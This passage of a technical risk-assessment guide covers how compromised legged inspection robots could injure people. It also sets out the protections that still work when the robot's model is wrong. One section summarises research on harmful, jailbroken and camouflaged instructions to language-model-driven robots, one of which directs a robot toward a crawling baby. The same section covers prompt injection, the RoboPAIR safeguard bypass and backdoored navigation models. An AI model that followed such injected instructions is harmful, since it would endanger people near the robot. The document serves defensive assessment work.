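That accuracy may not carry over to a walking robot, because its feet slip, which makes its motion harder to estimate. The accuracy figure also doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Spot updates its position at least twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour, so a check that raised a false alarm on 1% of updates would do so at least 72 times an hour. An assessor should ask whether the robot compares separate position estimates and, if so, how often false alarms stop it.

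### Instructions to robots that use language models

Some experimental robots use a language model to turn written directions into movement. Anyone who can get text to the model may be able to change the route.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadNAVer*, wrote 200 harmful instructions, 50 for each of four aims: physical harm, invasion of privacy, damage to property and misleading behaviour. One instruction was for the robot to run towards a crawling baby. The attacker could give instructions but could not see or change the model.

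The researchers gave the harmful instructions directly, after a jailbreak (wording meant to get a model past its safety training), or camouflaged at the end of ordinary directions. They tested five models in a simulator built from scans of real buildings, with pictures of people and objects added to the scenes.

| Delivery | Success in simulation, lowest to highest model | Average of the five models | Success on a real robot |
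|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85.5–95.8% | 91.9% | 10 of 10 |
| After a jailbreak | 54.3–83.8% | 69.8% | 9 of 10 |
| Camouflaged | 88.3–97.0% | 92.6% | 7 of 10 |

The average success rate across all three methods is about 85%. The paper claims an average of over 90%, which is true only of the direct and camouflaged instructions. Lyu and colleagues think the jailbreaks did worse because their wording set off the models' safety filters. A filter that looks for jailbreak wording would therefore miss the more effective attacks.

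The real-robot trials used two of the five models. InternVL3 complied in all 15 attempts and Gemini 2.0 in 11 of 15. With Gemini, camouflaged instructions worked in only two of five attempts on the robot, compared with 92.5% in simulation, but five attempts are too few to explain the difference. The paper reports no speeds, distances or collisions for these trials. Its human raters judged the models' written reasoning, so the success rates measure compliance and can't be used as injury rates.

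*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker slips text into a model's input to override the user's instruction. The attacker tried to make the robot miss its target or take a worse path. The attacker could not see inside the robot's software, but could refine the text beforehand on a similar system. The attack succeeded in 75% of tests on an indoor navigation program and 100% on an outdoor one for flying robots, which the paper averages to an overall figure of 87.5%.

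The indoor figure needs careful interpretation because the program navigated poorly even without an attack. With GPT-3.5, its score for reaching the goal efficiently fell from 14.30 out of 100 before the attack to 3.56 after it, but the program's average deviation from the correct path rose only slightly, from 8.49 to 8.76. With GPT-4, the deviation rose more, from 7.07 to 9.51. The paper doesn't give the number of test runs, but the indoor success rates in its main comparison are all multiples of one-sixteenth, allowing for rounding, which suggests a small test.

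Liu and colleagues also tried a simple defence that put a reminder of the original goal before each instruction. It lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 68.8%. They report no trial on a physical robot.

Neither study's figures apply directly to Spot or ANYmal on a normal inspection round. Spot follows a recorded route, and the model that reads its gauges does not appear to steer it. The risk arises if a site adds a language model so that staff can request inspections in plain words, or lets text from maintenance tickets or inspection reports create new missions. Such additions are feasible on commercial hardware. Sabouri cites RoboPAIR, an attack that got past the safeguards of a language model controlling a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, in every attempt.

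Someone who could edit the words Spot's hazard detector searches for might stop it from detecting ladders, even though the detector does not follow instructions. An assessor should find out who can change those words.

### Access to the robot's computer and control link

The most direct evidence on commercial legged robots comes from public records of security flaws, known as CVEs. In October 2025, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that military forces use for patrols (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*). The control link had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could pose as the operator's tablet and send any valid command. The robot also accepted connections through open ports, and its control app contained login details.

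In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three more flaws, in a later version of the control app. The first let someone on the robot's Wi-Fi network move it, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop without logging in. The second let an attacker share the operator's session and control some functions unnoticed. The third let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Neither INCIBE notice listed a fix or any known attacks for the six flaws.

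The Chinese manufacturer Unitree makes the Go2 and the larger B2, both four-legged robots. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) reports that a flaw in their Bluetooth set-up let an attacker run commands with full control of the operating system. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researchers who found the flaw say that one infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous, reports that Unitree said a fix might take years.

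An operator can also trigger an attack unknowingly. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* describes a flaw that could let an attacker on the same network plant code on a Go2. The code ran with full control when someone pressed a particular controller button, and it remained after a restart. The operator would see the robot misbehave after an ordinary button press and might well suspect a faulty controller.

More recent flaws affect Unitree's G1, a humanoid whose firmware has the same origins as the Go2's. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker take full control via Bluetooth without pairing, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes one that gives full control via a nearby network. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth attack reached the computer that controls walking. It also reports that in July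 2026 Unitree fixed a faulty ownership check in its cloud service through which an account holder could reach other people's G1 robots. A fleet server deserves the same scrutiny, since one break-in could affect every robot it manages.

Robots may also keep connections that their operators don't know about. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports serious flaws alongside two layers of encryption, based on a physical teardown, software inspection and observation of network traffic. A supplier's statement that a robot uses encryption is therefore very little evidence that the robot is secure.

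Attackers can also compromise a robot through its updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records that an unauthorised person could alter Unitree's firmware updates and the robots would still trust them. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's current products as of 26 February 2026. The finders' advisory, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), explains that the robot cannot distinguish the manufacturer's package from someone else's. An altered package could replace the whole operating system and leave a backdoor that survives later updates.

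The attacker would still need to get the altered package onto the robot. When AHA! published the flaw, there was no publicly documented way to do that without the owner's knowledge. AHA! suggests digital signatures as a defence, because only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can produce a valid one. AHA! had not notified Unitree, citing past hostility to such reports.

Sabouri lists no public CVE for Spot or ANYmal. He describes signed firmware and a separate encryption key for each Spot, but found no published independent security audit of ANYmal. The lack of records may mean few outsiders have looked. An assessor should therefore ask both manufacturers for test reports and search the CVE databases again before signing off.

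### Taking control or changing the model

An attacker who controls the robot's computer may not need to alter the navigation model. They can send movement commands directly, and the weight file will still match the supplier's hash. An attacker who only poses as the operator has less freedom, because the robot's speed limits and obstacle avoidance may still apply.

Full control also lets an attacker change what the model receives. Li and colleagues describe an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it, so that an unaltered model receives false data. The attacker could also edit the stored map without changing the model, for example by removing the stairs mode from one edge.

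An attacker with the same access could replace the weight file with a backdoored one, which could remain in place after the attacker loses access. None of the vulnerability records above describes anyone doing this to a navigation model, but full control of the computer that stores the file would normally be enough. A hash check can reveal the replacement if it runs on separate, trusted equipment. If it runs on the compromised computer, the attacker could make it return the expected result.

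| Route | Access the attacker needs | How long it lasts | What the operator might see | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial object or pattern | A chance to leave something on the route | Until someone removes it | An odd object; a detour, stop or missed hazard | Patches on real arms; objects that fool camera and lidar in simulation |
| False lidar points | A device beside a known route, and the lidar type | While the robot is in range, though the position error can remain | The robot leaves its path, perhaps with no alarm | Real ground vehicle |
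| Harmful instruction | A way to get text to a language model that steers the robot | One task, or as long as the text stays in the input | An unexpected route; perhaps the text in a log | Real robot in BadNAVer; PINA tests without a physical robot |
| Posing as the operator | The control network, or a port on the robot | While the attacker stays connected | Nothing unusual at first, or loss of control | Flaws in the commercial Vision 60 |
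| Control of the computer | Bluetooth range or the same network, for the Unitree flaws | Sometimes after a restart | Perhaps nothing until the robot moves wrongly | Flaws in commercial Unitree robots |
| Altered update | A way to get the robot to install a file | Possibly through later updates | What looks like a normal update | Altered packages that Unitree robots would trust; no documented covert installation |
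| Replaced model file | Control of the computer that stores it | Until someone restores the file | Normal rounds until the trigger appears | Not shown in these vulnerability records |

For the last four routes, the robot's status screen and logs are weak evidence, because the attacker may control the computer or connection that supplies them. A fixed site camera can show whether the robot followed the path recorded in its log, and a separate record of network traffic can show whether an unknown device sent it commands. The assessor should check that the site keeps these records long enough to compare them with the robot's logs after an unexplained movement.

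## Tracing a wrong movement to an injury

An assessor who knows how someone could compromise a robot still has to work out who would get hurt. A wrong command that gets past the programmed control software can cause injury only if the robot exposes someone to a hazard. Safety engineers call this exposure a hazardous situation. Even then, the person may step aside or suffer only a bruise.

For each wrong output, an assessor can ask what the robot would do and what else would have to happen before someone was hurt. The table gives the answers for seven situations on an inspection round.

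| What goes wrong in navigation | Hazardous situation | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses a path through an occupied spot | The robot walks into a person | The person doesn't notice it or has no room to move |
| The software treats an occupied path as clear | The robot fails to stop | No other system commands a stop in time |
| The planner steers close to a wall or pipe | The robot traps someone against equipment | The person is in the gap |
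| The gait network misplaces a foot | The robot falls on stairs | Someone is below or beside it |
| The robot halts in the wrong place | It blocks an escape route | People need the route before anyone moves the robot |
| The position or route is wrong | The robot enters an area its explosion protection doesn't cover | Gas or dust is present, the robot ignites it, and someone is close |
| The robot skips an inspection point | A fault goes unnoticed | The fault gets worse and nobody else catches it |

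The manufacturer's instructions help to fill in such a table. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) requires a risk assessment for every application and prohibits interference with the robot's sensors. An attacker will ignore that prohibition, so the assessor has to add deliberate interference to the table. Boston Dynamics also expects Spot to meet bystanders only very briefly on automatic rounds, but a compromised robot may turn towards people it would normally pass.

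### Hitting someone or stopping too late

By default, Spot is set to stay about 7.5 cm away from obstacles, and operators can add up to 50 cm of clearance. At the default setting, a sideways error of 10 cm could make Spot hit an obstacle it would otherwise have passed. Boston Dynamics also warns that obstacle avoidance may miss moving obstacles, so Spot can hit a walking person even if nobody has tampered with it.

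Whether a robot stops in time depends mainly on its speed. The example here uses a mass of 32.5 kg and a top speed of 1.6 metres a second, from the specification sheet Boston Dynamics' *Spot*. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With an assumed reaction time of 0.5 seconds and assumed braking of 2 m/s²:

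d = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.80 + 0.64 = 1.44 m

Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* tells people to keep 2 metres away from the robot. That is enough if the person stands still. But a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 2.08 metres in the 1.3 seconds that the robot needs to react and brake, which raises the gap needed to at least 3.52 metres.

The two assumptions look reasonable for Spot on flat ground. Spot's 2023 instructions give a maximum response time of 0.2 seconds and a maximum stopping distance of 1 metre for a stop that cuts power to the motors. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the formula gives a stopping distance of 0.96 metres. The other 0.3 seconds in the example allow for detecting the person and sending the stop signal. A slope can make the stopping distance longer.

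The gap also has to be within the robot's detection range. The specification sheet gives a sensing range of 4 metres, while the 2023 instructions give about 2 metres for the depth cameras. A robot that detected the walking person at 4 metres would stop with about half a metre to spare. At 2 metres, the two would collide after about 0.6 seconds, with the robot still moving at 1.3 metres a second. An assessor should ask for the distance at which the robot, as installed, reliably detects a moving person.

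All these figures apply only if the robot receives a command to stop. If it relies on the compromised model to detect people, it may never receive that command and may hit a person at full speed.

### How hard the robot would hit

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits on the force and pressure of contact with each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* how to calculate a safe speed from these limits. They model the collision as a robot of mass m_R moving at speed v into a stationary body part of mass m_H, with the soft tissue between them acting as a spring of stiffness k.

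The tissue compresses until the robot and the body part move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The spring has by then stored all the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

½μv² = F²/2k, where μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H)

Rearranging gives the peak force:

F = v·√(μk)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.

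For the lower leg, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a mass of 75 kg, a stiffness of 60 N/mm and a force limit of 130 N. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives the same stiffness and force limit. The 130 N limit applies when something clamps the leg. For a brief impact with a leg that is free to move, the limit doubles to 260 N. In the Spot example:

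μ = (32.5 × 75)/(32.5 + 75) ≈ 22.7 kg

F = 1.6 × √(22.7 × 60,000) ≈ 1,870 N

The result is about seven times the limit. To keep the force within 260 N, the robot would have to move no faster than about 0.22 metres a second, less than half the speed of Spot's slow setting. The next table applies the same assumptions to that speed, Spot's three manual speed settings and the experimental learned gait that drove Spot at over 5.2 metres a second.

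| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Gap needed if a person approaches at 1.6 m/s | Force on the leg of a person standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 m/s | 0.12 m | 1.10 m | 260 N |
| 0.5 m/s (slow) | 0.31 m | 1.51 m | 580 N |
| 0.9 m/s (medium) | 0.65 m | 2.17 m | 1,050 N |
| 1.6 m/s (fast) | 1.44 m | 3.52 m | 1,870 N |
| 5.2 m/s (experimental gait) | 9.36 m | 14.32 m | 6,070 N |

The force is proportional to the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If both move at 1.6 metres a second and neither slows down, the calculated force doubles to about 3,730 N.

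Equipment also increases the force. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* (2023) lists a weight of 43.5 kg for a Spot fitted out for research, which raises the force at top speed to about 2,060 N. An assessor should weigh the robot with the equipment it will carry on site. The legs need a separate calculation because *Spot Specifications* gives 1.6 metres a second as the body's speed and notes that individual legs can move faster.

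### What the force limits mean

The calculation probably overstates the force in an ordinary collision. It assumes that the tissue stores all the lost energy, but the robot's legs would give a little and many blows would be glancing. The 75 kg figure is also cautious. According to Zanella and colleagues, a thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 uses the whole body's weight for the legs because a standing person can't easily pull a leg back. With 9.8 kg, the force on the lower leg would be about 1,080 N.

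The robot's effective mass is also debatable. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass of a robot arm as half its moving mass plus its load. Treating Spot the same way lowers the force to about 1,430 N, but a walking robot's whole body moves towards the person, so the full mass is the safer assumption. With either change alone, the force is still more than four times the limit.

DGUV explains that the pressure limits come from tests on 100 people, who indicated when pressure began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the threshold for injuries below level 1, a minor injury, on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A contact at 260 N should therefore cause less than a minor injury. An assessor can't tell from the calculation whether a force above the limit, such as 1,870 N, would cause a bruise or a fracture, and needs other evidence to judge severity.

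A robot has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit, so smooth covers are not enough. Rounded edges lower the pressure by spreading the force over a larger area. On the shin, the pressure limit for a brief impact is 440 N/cm², so 1,870 N spread evenly over 4.3 cm² would meet the pressure limit but still exceed the force limit.

If the decision depends on the exact force, the assessor can have it measured. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) describes test methods for contact between people and robots. The assessor can then compare the result with newer limits for 29 places on the body. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, derived these limits by testing more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressure device.

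The calculation can understate the danger because the force formula doesn't cover falls. Spot's body is about 61 cm high when it walks, so it would hit a standing adult around the knee and could knock them over. A fall onto steel grating might do more damage than the impact. DGUV does say that a robot must not knock the operator over. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact between people and machines, excludes injuries from falls after contact. ISO has sent the draft back to its committee and has not published it.

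A technician lying down to reach a valve has their head at the height of the robot. DGUV limits contact force to 130 N on the skull and 65 N on the face, and does not allow these limits to be doubled for brief impacts. It also says that robot systems should rule out contact with the head. The assessor should therefore ask what posture people work in along the route.

These limits are only a point of comparison for a patrol robot. ISO wrote the specification for industrial robot systems, although ISO notes that the safety principles can be useful for other robots. Boston Dynamics doesn't intend Spot to share tasks with people in the same space.

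### Trapping someone against equipment

A person standing between the robot and a pipe can't move back when the robot hits them. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the mass of a trapped body part as infinite, so that the reduced mass equals the robot's mass. The initial force at 1.6 metres a second then rises from 1,870 N to about 2,230 N.

If the robot keeps walking, it also pushes continuously, and the lower 130 N limit applies. On level ground, it can push no harder than its weight times the friction coefficient between its feet and the floor. With a coefficient of 0.4, the minimum in Boston Dynamics' instructions, a 32.5 kg robot can push with at most 128 N, just under the limit. With a coefficient of 0.6, it could push with up to 191 N. A robot that falls onto someone's leg and stays there presses with up to its full weight, 319 N.

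The assessor should look for places where the robot passes within a person's width of a wall, pipe or handrail. Spot is 50 cm wide and can use corridors as narrow as 60 cm, where a person can't stand beside it. A fault that makes the robot stop pushing when it meets resistance would reduce the harm, but an attacker who controls the gait could prevent the robot from stopping.

### Falling on stairs

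A fall on stairs can release much more energy than a collision on level ground. A 32.5 kg robot moving at 1.6 metres a second has about 42 joules of kinetic energy. Falling 3 metres adds about 960 joules, or 23 times as much. A robot tumbling down a staircase loses some of that energy on each step, but a person at the bottom could still suffer a serious injury.

Cutting power to the motors, the usual response to an emergency, can also cause the fall. Spot may tip over if someone does this on a slope or stairs. Rainbow Robotics' *Mechanical Safety*, part of the manual for another four-legged robot, tells operators not to force a stop on stairs and warns that the robot can strike people nearby when it falls or corrects its posture.

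If Spot loses its control signal on stairs, it tries to leave the staircase before it stops, and this can override other movement commands. Someone who jams the signal might therefore make the robot walk up or down towards people on the stairs. How it reacts on an automatic round depends on its settings, so the assessor should ask for these settings and test them with nobody on the stairs.

Boston Dynamics tells people to keep off stairs where Spot is active and out from under open rails. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, from a supplier of mapping equipment for Spot, also rules out stairways with open sides and work near people on ladders. A compromised robot might use a staircase that isn't on its route, so the assessor should include every staircase the robot can physically reach.

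### Blocking an escape route

A robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone, by blocking an escape route. Boston Dynamics allows Spot on stairs as narrow as 64 cm. If the robot stops or falls on stairs that narrow, it leaves a gap of about 14 cm, and people escaping a gas leak would have to climb over the robot or turn back. Spot weighs over 30 kg, so moving it may take two people.

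An attacker could block an escape route with a backdoor that only makes the robot stop, like one of the movements in the TurtleBot3 study. A limit on speed or force would not help, and a protective stop would leave the robot where it is. For each narrow section of the robot's route, the assessor should check whether people have another way out and how long it would take to move the robot. The worst case is an attack timed to coincide with a real evacuation, because the staff who know how to move the robot may already have left.

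### Entering the wrong explosive area

Explosion protection depends on the robot staying in the areas for which it is certified. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X* says that the robot is certified for gas in Zone 1, where an explosive mixture is likely to form now and then in normal operation, and Zone 2, where one is unlikely and would not last long. ANYbotics excludes these areas:

- Zone 0, where an explosive gas mixture is present continuously or for long periods;
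- areas with explosive dust;
- areas with gases in group IIC, such as hydrogen and acetylene.

Staff must also charge the robot and refill its nitrogen outside the hazardous area.

The hydrogen exclusion shows why a small navigation error can matter. According to MarineLink, flameproof enclosures surround the battery and the twelve leg motors. Gas can enter these enclosures and ignite, but the narrow gaps in the casing cool the flame before it can reach the gas outside. A hydrogen flame can pass through narrower gaps than flames of the gases ANYmal X is certified for, so an enclosure that is safe beside a natural gas pipe may fail to contain a flame beside a hydrogen compressor.

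The boundary between two such areas may exist only as a line on a site drawing, with similar pipes on both sides. The robot might be unable to tell the areas apart from its camera images. It then stays on the right side only if its map, route and position estimate are correct. An error of 4.2 metres, like those in the experiments with false lidar points, could take it across the boundary.

A robot that enters a hazardous area it isn't certified for can cause an explosion only if gas or dust is present in the right concentration and the robot produces a spark, flame or hot surface that ignites it. These conditions will rarely coincide by chance, but someone who knows when a crew will vent or purge a line could send the robot in at that moment. A standard Spot or ANYmal has no certified explosion protection, so this risk applies to it in every hazardous area.

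An assessor can trace this hazard by laying the robot's map over the site's drawing of hazardous areas. They should mark every excluded area the robot could physically reach, including any behind a door that staff sometimes leave open. Which equipment may enter which area is a separate legal question.

A less dramatic risk is that a compromised planner keeps ANYmal X from returning to its dock, which stands outside the hazardous area. The robot runs for a little over three hours on a charge, so it may run out of power next to the equipment it was inspecting. People then have to go in and carry it out, which is the kind of entry the robot was meant to reduce.

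### Missed inspections

A robot that skips part of its round can cause harm indirectly. ANYbotics points out that leaks, overheating and mechanical wear can develop between visits, and gives this as a reason to inspect more often. The same reasoning applies if an attacker makes the robot miss a pump or photograph the wrong one. If the robot normally visits a pump every day but misses six visits in a row, a leak that starts just after the last proper visit could go unseen for a week instead of a day.

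A missed inspection can lead to injury only if the undetected fault becomes dangerous and fixed gas detectors, process alarms and passing staff all miss it. An assessor should therefore trace missed inspections separately from collisions, starting with a list of the faults that only the robot would find. If a fixed detector would also find a leak, the robot's absence matters much less.

A robot with a wrong position estimate can record an inspection as complete while its camera points at the neighbouring pump, so the mission report may not show the missed inspection. The assessor can compare a sample of images with the equipment they are supposed to show, particularly where two machines look alike.

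### Injury records

The attacks described so far come from experiments and records of software flaws, which don't show whether a compromised navigation model has ever injured anyone or how often inspection robots injure people by accident. In the *Spot User Guide*, Boston Dynamics lists collisions, falls onto people and pinch points as possible causes of injury, but these warnings don't show how often such injuries happen.

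An assessor needs accident records to answer either question. Sources include national workplace accident databases, collections of AI incidents, the manufacturer's own reports and the site's log of near misses. Searches should cover "mobile robot", "automated guided vehicle" and "quadruped" as well as product names, because the person who filled in the form may not have known the machine's name. Records for wheeled warehouse robots can help with assessing collisions, but they provide little information about a legged robot falling on stairs.

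Even a thorough search may not identify a compromise. An accident form might record that a robot struck a worker but not why it moved. If nobody saved the model files, logs and network records, investigators may mistake a deliberate attack for a malfunction. The assessor should check whether investigators looked for tampering before accepting that there was none.

The number of hours robots have worked near people matters as much as the number of injuries. If a manufacturer reports no injuries in 100,000 such hours, a common statistical rule (3 divided by the hours) gives an upper limit on the accident rate, with 95% confidence, of one injury in about 33,000 hours. A fleet of 20 robots working near people for five hours a day would reach 33,000 hours in less than a year. The rule assumes that accidents happen at a steady rate, so it gives no upper limit for attacks.

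## Finding the protections that work when the model is wrong

An inspection robot usually has several protections against collisions, such as obstacle avoidance, speed limits and an emergency stop. Some use the same equipment as the navigation model, so a single attack could compromise the model and defeat these protections too. An assessor can therefore check whether each protection shares a sensor, computer, network or software update with the model.

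An attacker can exploit what a protection shares with the navigation model. False laser points mislead everything that uses the same lidar. Someone who controls the navigation computer can switch off any protection that runs on it. On a shared network, an attacker may be able to block or forge a stop signal. If the model and the protection are updated together, one altered update can replace both.

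The table gives typical answers, which the assessor should check against the wiring and software of the robot on site. For Spot, Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) describes the security architecture and is a reasonable place to start.

| Protection | Sensor | Computer | Network | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | Shared | Shared | Not needed | Shared |
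| Speed limit in the navigation software | Shared | Shared | Shared if staff set it remotely | Shared |
| Virtual boundary on the map | Shared | Shared | Shared if a fleet server sends the map | Shared |
| Safety-rated laser scanner wired to a stop circuit | Separate, unless navigation uses it too | Separate | Not needed | Separate, unless one package updates both |
| Stop button wired to the motor power | Not needed | Separate | Not needed | Separate |
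| Stop command from a tablet or program | Not needed | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Supervision through the robot's cameras | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Locked door or fixed barrier | Not needed | Separate | Separate, unless the lock is on the same network | Separate |

A shared protection can still prevent ordinary accidents. The assessor just shouldn't count it against an attack on the part it shares.

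### Obstacle avoidance, speed limits and virtual boundaries

Boston Dynamics warns that Spot may collide with people even when its obstacle detection is on. One reason is that its cameras have gaps in their view, which run outward at 45 degrees from each hip, according to the company's *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*. The front gaps close about 2 metres from the robot, but the rear ones continue beyond the cameras' range. Spot remembers obstacles it has already mapped, so the danger is greatest for someone who stays in a gap during the robot's whole approach. A compromised planner could back the robot towards that person.

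Beilstein reports for the trade site Manufacturing.net that Spot needs an add-on unit called the EAP 2 to track moving people and forklifts. The assessor should check that the robot has one and ask whether navigation uses the same sensors as the tracking.

If Spot carries an arm, obstacle avoidance doesn't protect people from it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) explains that the feature covers only the body and legs, while the arm can reach about a metre beyond them. The arm and legs share a controller, so one compromise could affect both. The arm's software force limiter helps the robot keep its balance, and Boston Dynamics says it is not a safety function. The mechanical clutches on every joint except the gripper's are better protection, because they slip under too much torque whatever the software commands.

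Spot's speed settings limit how fast an operator can drive it by hand. Boston Dynamics gives no reliability rating for these settings or for obstacle avoidance, so an assessor shouldn't treat either as a safety function without further evidence from the company.

A virtual boundary is a line on the map that the software is supposed to keep the robot from crossing. It works only if the software's estimate of the robot's position is correct, so an attack using false lidar points could defeat it.

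Protections that work when the model is wrong matter most at a drop. In its older user guide, Boston Dynamics warns that Spot can't detect cliff edges and tells customers to block them with guardrails or safety netting. A strong enough rail stops the robot even if the software has miscalculated its position.

### Safety-rated scanners and stop circuits

A safety-rated laser scanner is a lidar designed to detect people reliably enough for a safety function. It monitors an area around the robot, called the protective field, and triggers a protective stop when something enters it. *Safety functions overview*, from the Danish maker of wheeled transport robots MiR, describes fields that change with the robot's speed. A separate function cuts motor power and applies spring-loaded brakes if the robot goes too fast.

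MiR rates its detection of people at performance level d. The standard ISO 13849-1 uses these levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest), to specify how reliably a safety function must work.

Even a highly rated function may have settings that an attacker could exploit. MiR's protective fields can be muted, and the robot may then move at up to 0.3 metres a second without using them to detect people. An assessor should check whether the navigation software can request muting. The robot also starts moving again two seconds after the field clears, so a compromised planner could resume its approach soon after someone stepped back.

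Protecting people with a single-plane scanner is harder on a legged robot. The robot's body tilts on stairs, so the scanner may detect the steps as obstacles or miss a person below. A supplier that offers such a scanner on a legged robot should show where its field falls on the site's slopes and staircases.

Spot's attachment ports include an input for an external safety device, so it can have a stop circuit without a scanner of its own. When the device opens a contact, Spot cuts power to all its motors within 0.2 seconds and comes to rest within a metre on flat ground. In its 2023 instructions, Boston Dynamics rates this stop at performance level c, with 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 910,000 hours. This rate covers equipment faults but not attacks.

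An assessor should inspect the ports, because the stop is disabled if they have only protective caps on them. The assessor should also find out what can open the contact. If only a button can open it, the robot won't stop automatically for a person.

Restarting needs the same attention, because a program can turn Spot's motors back on once the contact has closed again. An attacker who controls that program could make the robot resume as soon as the person leaves the scanner's field. A reset button on the robot would prevent this if the motors couldn't start until someone pressed it. MiR requires such a reset after an overspeed stop.

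Less information is public about ANYmal. Solcept, an engineering consultancy, says in *ANYmal Walking Robot Safety Functions* that it guided ANYbotics in developing safety functions to ISO 13849 and independently checked that they met the standard, but it doesn't give their performance levels. ANYbotics advertises several levels of emergency stop, but also relies on the robot's perception and obstacle avoidance to keep a safe distance. An assessor should ask for a list of the safety functions, with the performance level of each and the sensors and computer it uses.

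### Emergency stops and remote supervision

An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and reacts in time. If that takes two seconds, a robot walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 3.2 metres before the stop begins. Boston Dynamics says the emergency stop is never a primary protective measure, and people should use it only when they can see the robot and everything around it.

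The assessor also has to trace what happens after someone presses the stop button. A wired button can cut motor power without the navigation computer, whereas a button on a tablet sends a message that has to cross a network. Beilstein reports that Spot now has a physical stop button on its back. The button is easy to find, but pressing it means reaching for a moving robot.

Spot also has a software stop that relies on regular messages from outside programs. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that the robot cuts motor power if these messages stop for longer than a set time. The limit can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours. Since software release 3.3, customers have also been able to run the robot without the service. An assessor should find out whether the site uses the service and what time limit it has set.

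Such messages show only that the connection works. If the navigation model steers the robot towards someone, the messages continue and the robot keeps walking. The separate stop unit in Husarion's *EMU Configuration* has the same weakness. It halts a wheeled robot's motors when the robot's computer stops communicating, but an attacker who controls the computer can keep the communication going.

A remote supervisor may notice a wrong movement that an automatic check misses. But an attacker who controls the robot's computer could falsify its camera feed as well as its logs, so the supervisor also needs a fixed site camera on a separate network.

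In *Safety*, the Canadian manufacturer Clearpath Robotics tells customers not to consider its autonomous outdoor vehicles safe for unsupervised use around people. It wants a trained operator with a wireless emergency stop to watch the vehicle at all times. If the Wi-Fi fails, the vehicle keeps driving and the operator may be unable to stop it through its web interface. The wireless stop therefore needs its own radio link, and the vehicle should stop if that link fails. Otherwise, someone could disable the stop by jamming the signal.

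### Keeping people and robots apart

Restricted access can protect people without relying on the robot's software. Boston Dynamics' older guide, which sets the 2-metre distance, also warns against standing between Spot and a wall if that would bring people closer. The 2023 instructions use the same distance at the foot of a staircase. The 2025 manual allows a Spot with an arm at least 1.2 metres in front and behind and 2 metres to each side to complete a stop. An assessor should use the manual for the hardware and software on site, since the distances depend on both.

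A safety distance works only if people see the robot coming and have space to keep away. A barrier doesn't depend on their attention, but the assessor has to check that the robot can't get past it. Spot can open some doors with its arm during an automatic round, so a closed door may not be enough. A lock helps if the attacker can't open it through the robot's network, but it still has to let people leave in an emergency.

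Some sites keep people and robots apart by time, for example by sending in a maintenance crew while the robot is in its dock. If the schedule is on a fleet server, an attacker who breaks into it could start a round early. With Spot, the crew can prevent this by pressing the robot's motor lockout button before starting work. The button mechanically disconnects motor power, and software can't turn the motors on again while the lockout is engaged. It's no use once the robot is walking towards the crew.

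### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A wheeled robot can usually stop and stay upright. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* describes a wheeled robot whose emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped, then disconnects them. MiR's emergency stop cuts motor power at once, but the robot's spring-loaded brakes work without power.

Cutting power to a legged robot takes away its ability to balance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* warns that the legs of the company's robot don't lock when the power goes off, so the robot can still slide on a slope. Locking the joints wouldn't necessarily help, because a stiff robot can topple too. Boston Dynamics lets Spot's arm go limp in a safety-related stop, partly to prevent a stiff arm from flailing as the robot falls.

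A gentler option is to make the robot sit before it loses power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages developers to use a command that does this where possible. But sitting depends on the software that controls the legs, so the robot may not sit if an attacker has changed the gait network or controls the computer.

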